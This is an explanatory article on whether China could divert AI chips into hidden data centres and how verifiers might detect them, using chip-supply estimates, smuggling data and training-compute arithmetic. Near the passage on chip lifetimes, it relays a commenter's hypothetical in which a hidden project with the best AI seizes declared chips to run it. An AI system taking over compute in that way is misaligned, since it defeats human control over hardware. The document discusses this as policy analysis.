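# Could China hide part of its AI computing power in secret data centres, and how would outsiders find out?

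## What a covert data centre is and why anyone would look for one

A covert data centre is a facility that runs AI chips and whose existence or purpose a state conceals. The armed forces and intelligence agencies of several countries already run classified computers. But computing power has become one of the main inputs to advanced AI, and some researchers want the United States and China to agree on limits to its use. Such limits would have little effect if either country could hide a reserve of chips.

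For China, the question is whether the government could divert a few percent of the country's AI chips, meaning move them to an undisclosed facility, without foreign governments, inspectors or independent researchers noticing. If someone did notice, it also matters who and how soon. If China's AI chips together have the processing speed of 2.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, then 3% of the total is equivalent to 84,000 H100s. The total is an estimate, since nobody outside China has a count. A diversion of that size is hypothetical, but it would be large enough to worry about, even though an outsider's estimate of the total could easily be wrong by more than 3%.

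### Chips, buildings and a common unit

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A language model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training the model (adjusting the numbers until its output improves) and running it afterwards are both essentially arithmetic on those numbers. An ordinary processor could do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single multiplication or addition.

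The chips sit in servers, commonly eight to a server. At that rate, 84,000 H100s would fill 10,500 servers. A data centre is the building that holds the servers along with their power supply, cooling and cabling. The cabling matters because training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so a warehouse of unconnected chips is not much use for it.

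Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, attribute progress in AI to the large-scale use of specialised chips and to better algorithms. Someone can memorise an algorithm and take it elsewhere, but chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues therefore think a limit on chip use is practical to verify, which is the reason to count chips rather than researchers or research papers. As algorithms improve, the same chips produce a more capable model, so a hidden cluster of fixed size becomes more useful each year it stays hidden.

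China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips and domestic ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, so adding them up requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the number of chips of a given type needed to match the peak processing speed of one Nvidia H100, which is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision most common in training. The 84,000 H100-equivalents in the example could therefore be 84,000 H100s or 168,000 chips half as fast, which would take up more room.

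The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it counts only peak speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak as the H100 and so counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, but it has about three-quarters more memory and reads from it faster, which is a real advantage when running large models. The unit also ignores networking, so 84,000 chips in one hall count the same as 84,000 scattered over fifty towns, although the first group could train a large model much more easily. It ignores software too. Programmers have spent well over a decade refining the tools for Nvidia's chips, and a chip with less mature tools usually spends more time idle. The H100-equivalent is therefore reasonable for measuring how much computing power a country owns, but rather poor for predicting what a particular cluster could do.

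### Watching with and without an agreement

As of December 2026, no agreement limits China's computing power or requires China to disclose how much it has, so its data centres cannot yet be classed as "declared" or "undeclared". China breaks no promise to a foreign government if a data centre is missing from public records, and the centre may belong to a company that dislikes publicity.

Foreign intelligence services monitor China's computing power for their own purposes, even without its help. The United States has a particular reason to do so, because it restricts which chips China may buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened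 the rules again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. This kind of monitoring produces an estimate of capability, and an error of 84,000 H100-equivalents may do no more than make someone's forecast wrong.

Under an agreement, China would hand over a list of its chips and their locations, called a baseline declaration, and would allow some form of checking. The verifier, an outside party that checks compliance, could then compare the list with what it finds. This makes the job easier in one respect, because a large cluster missing from the list would be a violation whatever its purpose, and showing that a building contains undeclared chips is far simpler than showing what the chips are calculating.

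In another respect, an agreement makes secret data centres harder to find, because it gives China a stronger motive to hide them. Today a secret cluster keeps China's work hidden and perhaps offers some protection from sabotage. If everyone else had stopped large training runs, the same cluster could give China a lead. Chips that vanish before the agreement begins never appear on the baseline declaration, so inspectors who check only the declared sites will find everything in order. The main defence against that is whatever estimate of China's computing power foreign governments and researchers had made before the agreement.

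### Two proposals that depend on finding hidden chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has argued for many years that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, aims to prevent anyone from building such a system, which they call artificial superintelligence, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough to have ruled out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues say took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents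 together outside a monitored facility.

A rough calculation suggests why the limit might be set at 16 H100s. An H100 running at 40% of its peak, a fair rate for a well-run training job, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The 84,000 in the example's hidden cluster would need less than nine hours if they could keep up the same rate. That cluster is 5,250 times the permitted size, so nobody could pass it off as a borderline case or a clerical error under these rules. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 84,000 would cost roughly $2.6 billion, which is not much of an obstacle for a government.

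They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that under it the United States would lose its lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They say every party would want assurance that the others had no secret projects. They would find the chips by combining supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). They warn that delay makes this harder, because chips spread and supply chains grow less concentrated. Any limit on large-scale training, whether or not extinction risk is the reason for it, runs into the same problem of undeclared chips.

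The second proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026 and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. MIRI's draft would restrict both large training runs and research into better algorithms. According to readers discussing the announcement online, Plan A instead lets data centres keep growing and puts much of its effort into slowing algorithmic progress.

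One reader pointed out that this choice matters for concealment, because a sudden algorithmic advance has a larger effect when computing power is plentiful and algorithms lag behind. Another reader, responding to a stricter variant that a third had suggested, thought that both governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. Once each side knew of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if both feared the technology enough to hold back voluntarily. These are comments under a web page, and none of them gives numbers, though Plan A tries to estimate how large hidden projects might be. The objection is still serious, because the danger would come late in an agreement's life, after years in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

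### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Neither proposal is close to what the two governments have discussed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials argued that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, had described the planned agenda: AI-directed cyberattacks, a scheme for laboratories in both countries to share warnings of threats, and American complaints that Chinese firms copy American models.

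A summit in Washington later that month produced a standing dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

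On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Bessent was a little more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

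None of these published outcomes mentions counting chips, declaring them or inspecting them. An incident channel doesn't require either government to reveal what it owns. It might still be a first step, since the hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up in 1963, nine years before the first American-Soviet limits on missiles. For now, though, outsiders looking for hidden Chinese data centres are in the first of the two situations, with no declaration to check.

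### Suspicion and evidence

No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has diverted AI chips into a hidden facility, though there is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies can obtain the use of very good chips. Pao recounts a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, more than $3 billion of it in computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and the machines ended up serving ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers. In the chip trade, "diversion" means that chips reach buyers whom export rules are meant to exclude, and the Aivres case raises that worry. But these were commercial companies using computing power for their own business, outside China, through what Pao calls a loophole in the American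 rules, so the case gives no reason to think that Beijing has a secret stockpile.

One suspected site is a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing, which the *Financial Times* brought to public notice. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that it could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, was giving a personal opinion. He reasons that a command centre explains the heavy security, that the site has room to grow, that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat, and that training works best on a single large campus.

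Every step of this is possible, but nearly all of it would be equally true if the complex were only a command centre. Armies guard their headquarters, dig bunkers under them and buy more land than they need. Size and secrecy would support the data-centre theory only if they were more likely with a data centre than without one, and they are not. Webster's comparison with Meta's Louisiana campus is also weaker than it looks, because the 92 acres the article gives for the campus is its planned floor space, and the land around it covers more than 2,000 acres.

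Webster writes that there is "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing at the site, and the article's picture of excavators at work is labelled as generated by ChatGPT. Webster also notes that a government committed to such a programme would try to hide the traces, which is true but doesn't support the theory, because it applies equally to any guarded compound in China. Better evidence would be something that a large cluster needs and a headquarters doesn't, such as a power supply far beyond what offices and bunkers could use. Webster looked for such infrastructure, in what the article calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, and found none.

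## How large a hidden cluster would have to be to matter

A verifier could not account for every AI chip in China, so it would have to decide how small a missing cluster is still worth finding. Nuclear inspectors use a threshold called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the material needed for one bomb. There is no agreed equivalent for AI chips. A MIRI researcher, answering the objection that countries would cheat on the institute's draft agreement, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even if the rest of the scheme worked. Some would be chips hidden in advance, and others would be gaming processors adapted for AI. The 84,000 in the worked example falls inside that range, but missing 10,000 would be a very different problem from missing 500,000.

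### What six months of training would produce

The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run. With H100s again running at 40% of their peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the example's cluster would perform this much in six months (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds):

84,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same sum gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 10,000 H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁷ for 500,000.

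The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models. So 3% of China's chips could in principle match it in half a year. The 10,000-chip cluster would deliver an eighth of that computation, which is still about three times what went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

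However, Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers now say little about the size of their runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training computation has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has continued, the largest runs of December 2026 are closer to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The example's cluster of 84,000 H100-equivalents could manage only a tenth of that, which would put it about a year and a half behind the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 would be nearly three years behind, and one of 500,000 only three or four months. These lags cover raw computation only, and they depend on a trend that outsiders can't currently check.

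Changing the 40% figure has a fairly small effect on the result. The example's cluster would deliver 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% and nearly 7 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The assumption that all the chips sit close enough together to work on one calculation is more generous. Systems of that size do exist, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading ones had passed 100,000 chips by the spring of 2025.

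The figures above also assume that a single training run gets the whole six months, which is generous. Developers spend computing power on experiments first, which is why Epoch AI compares the final training runs of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai with their total research spending. If a hidden project spent half its time on experiments, the figures above would be halved.

On the other hand, the project could run for longer. In Epoch AI's analysis, the drawback of a long training run is that the developer can't switch to the better chips and methods that appear in the meantime. That drawback would be much smaller if an agreement had stopped everyone else. Over two years, 84,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

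Even so, a hidden cluster would have far less computing power than a large country could build openly. Epoch AI estimated that an American national project, funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The cluster in the example would take almost 190 years to complete that run, and a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than 30.

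### Whether the rest of the world keeps moving

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and devotes roughly half of them to AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's computing power, and about 1/200 of what everyone else uses for research. The AI Futures Project argues that the hidden project would advance very slowly, because computing power is a main driver of progress.

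In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains its reasoning about how slowly a hidden cluster would make progress. If China concealed 1.5% of its computing power and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, the scenario's team calculates that it would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and to gain a decisive advantage from it. Plan A is meant to have served its purpose by then.

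Diverting 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 18% of the 2.8 million that China may have today, so it would be a small diversion only if China's stock grows several times over by 2029. The figure is also on the low side compared with the team's median estimate of what a competent Chinese effort could divert, which was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection. That is still under 1% of 200 million, but it is three times as much hardware. The team admits that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

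The comparison with the whole world is also open to question, because no single developer has all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. A company with that share in 2029 would have 20 to 30 million H100-equivalents, or 40 to 60 times the hidden project's 500,000, rather than 400 times. Under Plan A, the comparison with the whole world still makes sense, because all AI research would be public and the hidden project would be competing with everyone's combined efforts. Under an agreement that let companies keep their research secret, the smaller ratio would be the right one.

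What the verifier fears matters more. If the fear is that China will overtake everyone else, the hidden cluster's size relative to the rest of the world's computing power matters, and a cluster of fixed size becomes less dangerous as the rest grows. If the fear is that somebody will build an AI that nobody can control, the other 200 million chips do little to reduce the danger, and the verifier needs to know whether the hidden cluster can reach the dangerous level, and when.

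How much a hidden cluster of a given size matters thus depends on the agreement in force. In the discussion of Plan A, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips, a little larger than the example's, would bring little strategic advantage if the world kept building data centres, but might bring a large one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. In the second case, the writer suggested, the project could by 2040 have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else was making progress. The writer did not think the outcome was obvious either way.

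Another participant replied that most chips probably break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would have to cheat again to get replacements. MIRI also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, but knows of no good estimate of how fast they wear out, so a verifier would be unwise to rely on that decline.

The participant also saw a danger in keeping the chip industry. In a world full of data centres and robots, a small hidden project that had built the best AI might seize a few percent of the declared chips and run its system on them. Someone with 84,000 hidden chips would then need them only until the model was built. Dismantling the chip industry would remove that danger but make the hidden chips more valuable, and I don't see a threshold for the size of a hidden cluster that suits both cases.

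### Ideas that need little hardware

Under Plan A, a hidden project could read about new methods instead of having to invent them all itself. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback of public research, so it wants most progress to come from added chips, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed together with particular hardware. An agreement that kept research secret would slow the spread of ideas, but spies and people changing jobs would still bring ideas to the hidden project.

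A hidden project that obtained leaked research ideas would need much less hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 84,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 9,300 in two years and about 1,000 in four. If an agreement slowed the improvement to a factor of the square root of three (about 1.7) a year, the model would still take only about 9,300 in four years.

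Whether the hidden project could also make such advances itself depends partly on how much hardware they require. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examined this for 36 past innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. The innovations went into two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

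Many of the innovations used little computing power. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used a single machine with eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations, used the equivalent of two or three H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Using the same data, MIRI finds that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that its draft agreement would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

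Barnett's figures leave out a great deal: the failures that came before the published experiments, the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the later stages of training, which have since become more important. The hardware behind a typical innovation was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and the median computation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The clusters considered here could still run such experiments, since 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

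MIRI replies that a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, so researchers have to test it at scale. Under its draft agreement, inspectors would compare the code of every monitored run above 10²² FLOP with a list of approved techniques. A covert researcher could not run a large test on declared chips without revealing the new method, so all such tests would have to run on the hidden cluster.

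How much this helps depends on the size of the cluster. A test of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the computation used to train GPT-4, would occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month, so a project of that size could try perhaps a dozen ideas a year and do nothing else. The example's cluster of 84,000 would finish the same test in three and a half days, and 500,000 H100-equivalents would finish it in 14 hours. The need for testing is therefore a serious handicap at the bottom of MIRI's range and a modest one for the example's cluster.

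A hidden project also needs people. MIRI's researcher guesses that if the 500 best researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate, and suggests that inspectors could keep track of a group that small. The researcher calls the size of the slowdown a gut estimate. It also assumes that humans do the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it at the leading companies. A hidden cluster could run such systems, so fewer people would have to keep the secret, but the chips running them would not be available for experiments.

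### Running a model instead of training one

A government that wanted AI for hacking or military planning might not need to train a model. It could run an existing Chinese model, or a foreign one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it had stolen. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 700 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. Two ordinary servers with 16 of these chips between them hold 1,280 gigabytes, so they could run a copy of the model, and each copy can handle many requests at once.

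On that basis, 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies, and 84,000 could run more than 5,000. If the model were ten times larger, the 84,000 H100s could still run about 500. The H100-equivalent ignores memory and networking, which is a particular drawback here. Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that accounts for both, and a verifier worried mainly about the use of existing models would do better to use that index.

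A cheaper alternative to theft is to put large numbers of questions to someone else's model and train a new model on the answers. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models in ways like this. If that is right, a hidden project could start from a strong Chinese model and use its chips to adapt it, without repeating the original training.

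Military users may not need a hidden building. The intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP (2025) reported that large new AI data centres in China were already serving military applications, and that Chinese developers were offering AI products for drones and command systems. Strider sells this kind of research, so it benefits if the threat looks large. Still, outsiders had already found the data centres in the report, and with no agreement in force, China's armed forces can use such sites legally.

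No limit on chips would stop a state from running a stolen model, since even MIRI's allowance of 16 H100s is enough to run one copy of a large model. Counting chips can only limit how many copies run at once. Preventing the theft is the job of the security staff at the company that owns the model.

### Choosing a threshold

While countries compete openly, a verifier could reasonably concentrate on clusters of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Missing a cluster of 84,000 would be embarrassing, but it would matter less than China's known data centres. Under a long halt to frontier training, 84,000 would be far too many to miss, and the threshold should probably start at 10,000 or lower and come down as methods improve. These thresholds don't address whether a government would gain enough from such a cluster to risk cheating.

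The verifier would also become less sure of its threshold over time, because nobody outside the hidden project would know what its researchers had discovered. MIRI discusses one remedy, a closely supervised "shadow" project that would receive only as many chips as a covert one might have, to see how far it could get. The post's author is undecided about it, since a successful shadow project would have built what the agreement was meant to prevent.

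The table uses the same assumptions as the calculations above: 40% utilisation for six months, a Chinese total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 16 H100s for each copy of a large existing model.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's estimated total | Six-month training run (FLOP) | Plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Under 0.001% | 10²³ | Run one copy of a large existing model; try out new methods on a small scale |
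| 1,000 | 0.04% | 6 × 10²⁴ | Train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1; run about 60 copies of an existing one |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 6 × 10²⁵ | Train with about three times GPT-4's computation; run about 600 copies for cyber or military work; test new methods slowly |
| 84,000 | 3% | 5 × 10²⁶ | Match the computation of Grok 4; run about 5,000 copies; keep up a serious research programme during a halt |
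| 500,000 | 18% | 3 × 10²⁷ | Train within a few months of the late-2026 frontier, if past growth continued; run about 31,000 copies |

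## Estimating how many AI chips China has

The simplest way to look for a hidden cluster of 84,000 H100-equivalents would be to add up all the chips China has acquired, subtract those in known data centres and see whether any were left over. Both totals would have to be very accurate. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and a verifier wants a 95% chance of noticing the diversion and at most a 5% chance of mistaking an innocent discrepancy for a violation. The 90% interval for the leftover (the range with a 90% chance of containing the true number) then can't be wider than the diversion. In the example, that allows an error of 42,000 either way, or 1.5% of 2.8 million, but published estimates are much less accurate.

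### Adding up the supply

The figure of 2.8 million comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. For one of them, Aqib Zakaria counted computing power from legal imports, smuggling, Chinese chipmakers, and foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers. The table gives the results in H100-equivalents. The last column shows the width of each interval divided by 84,000. Subtraction would work only if the total's value in that column were 1 or less.

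| Source | Central estimate | 90% interval | Width ÷ 84,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 14 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 6 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 14 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 36 |

Zakaria has the most confidence in the figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold to China. About half of that figure comes from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules and which each count as only 15% of an H100. Even this figure's interval is twice as wide as the diversion in the example, mainly because Nvidia sold its older A100 worldwide until October 2022 and outsiders can only guess how many went to China.

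Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents, and nine smaller companies made the rest. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips they shipped. Converting those counts into H100-equivalents adds more error because some chips may not reach their advertised speed.

Zakaria had no sales figures for smuggled and rented chips, so the estimate uses a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the analyst sets a plausible range for each unknown, and a computer draws random values from those ranges many thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. The spread shows how uncertain the estimate is, but only if the ranges are right. News that American prosecutors had charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro with smuggling raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The increase of 72,000 is nearly the size of the example's hidden cluster.

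More than a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents are rented chips outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. China's government would have to import these chips before moving them to a secret building at home, so a diversion would have to come out of the remaining stock of roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The example's 84,000 would be 4.6% of that stock.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. If Chinese customers use 1% of those, they are renting 90,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would give a figure.

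The count of chips in known data centres, which is subtracted from the estimated total, is also unreliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries using a list of verified computing clusters, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure was opaque. Without a declaration from China, a verifier would find a very large number of chips unaccounted for even if China were hiding none.

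### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's other article, by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and everything else would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, for instance at night, so Corvino divides by an assumed 55% utilisation. Training needs about 298 million H100-hours a year, and a training chip supplies 2,336 of them if it runs for four months at 80% utilisation. Together these give the smallest number of chips that could do the work:

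237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 558,000

Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all China's AI chips are running at any given moment. The rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve.

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 20% figure, which Corvino bases on conversations and on ranges that others have proposed. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino says each percentage point changes the estimate by 186,000, which is the average over that range. The effect is smaller near 20%, but going from 20% to 21% still lowers the estimate by about 130,000.

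There are two reasons to think 20% is too low. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in May 2026, describes compute shortages as holding back Chinese AI, and companies short of chips would not willingly leave four-fifths of them unused. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already allows for quiet nights and the months between training runs. On Corvino's figures, about 271,000 chips are in use at an average moment. If those are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million.

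Corvino and Zakaria, writing in ChinaTalk, say they compared results only after finishing, so they did not adjust their estimates to match. Their agreement is still weak evidence for the total, because Corvino's range is wide enough to agree with almost any plausible count. Also, the 20% is supposed to be a share of the chips China has bought, while Zakaria's 2.8 million includes a million that China rents. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

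Another drawback of estimating demand is that secret work leaves little demand to observe. Corvino allows 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems combined, but is less confident in that number than in any other. A hidden cluster of 84,000 would be nearly twice that allowance.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips matter especially here because they are already in China but missing from the official sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is 1.31 million wide, about 16 times the example's 84,000, so even a verifier who knew every other number exactly could not detect a diversion of that size by subtraction.

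Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is no such rate for chip smuggling.

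On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell, which could be 200 or 12,000 a year. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The 660,000 figure combines the two estimates.

Zakaria's figure of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's interval, but the two estimates share a source. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Zakaria started from that figure, and Epoch AI took parts of its grey-market calculation from the same work. Epoch AI's figures also imply a total of nearly 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, but Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for most legal imports and for Huawei. A mistake in the shared data would affect both totals, so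 comparing them would not expose it.

The cases of Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged 300,000. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, denies smuggling. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Epoch AI lists the missing chips as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents.

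*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, though Nvidia hasn't said how many were there. The discrepancy, which was larger than the example's hidden cluster, may therefore have come from a real loss or an incomplete search. This case involved a single customer audited by its own supplier, so a dispute over a whole country's stock would be much harder to settle.

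### Huawei's output and the memory that limits it

Zakaria's count mostly stops at the end of 2025, and Huawei has made many more chips since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce this year. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed sales in December 2025. If nothing else had changed, these additions would bring China's total to about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of 84,000 would be 2.3% of that total, and Huawei now makes the equivalent of 84,000 H100s in about five weeks.

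Huawei would make more AI chips if it had more memory. Each chip needs a large amount of very fast memory next to the processor, and the best type is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM. That was enough for one to two million AI chips, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out this year.

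Chinese suppliers can't yet fill the gap. CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, has started to produce an advanced type of HBM in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. The shortage has raised prices, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT going up by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

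A scarce part could be useful to a verifier. If every AI chip needed HBM, and outsiders knew how much HBM China had, they could work out the largest number of chips it could have made. Huawei has weakened that check by designing around the shortage. Epoch AI's breakdown of this year's 1.5 million chips is as follows:

| Chips in 2026 | Model | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | Ascend 950PR | Slower, more widely available memory, which Chinese firms can supply |
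| 430,000 | Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips need no HBM, so even a perfect count of HBM would not limit the estimate of how many there are. The number for the other half is also uncertain. Downing reports that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. If Chinese production is still as small as that article suggests, the 240,000 figure may be too high.

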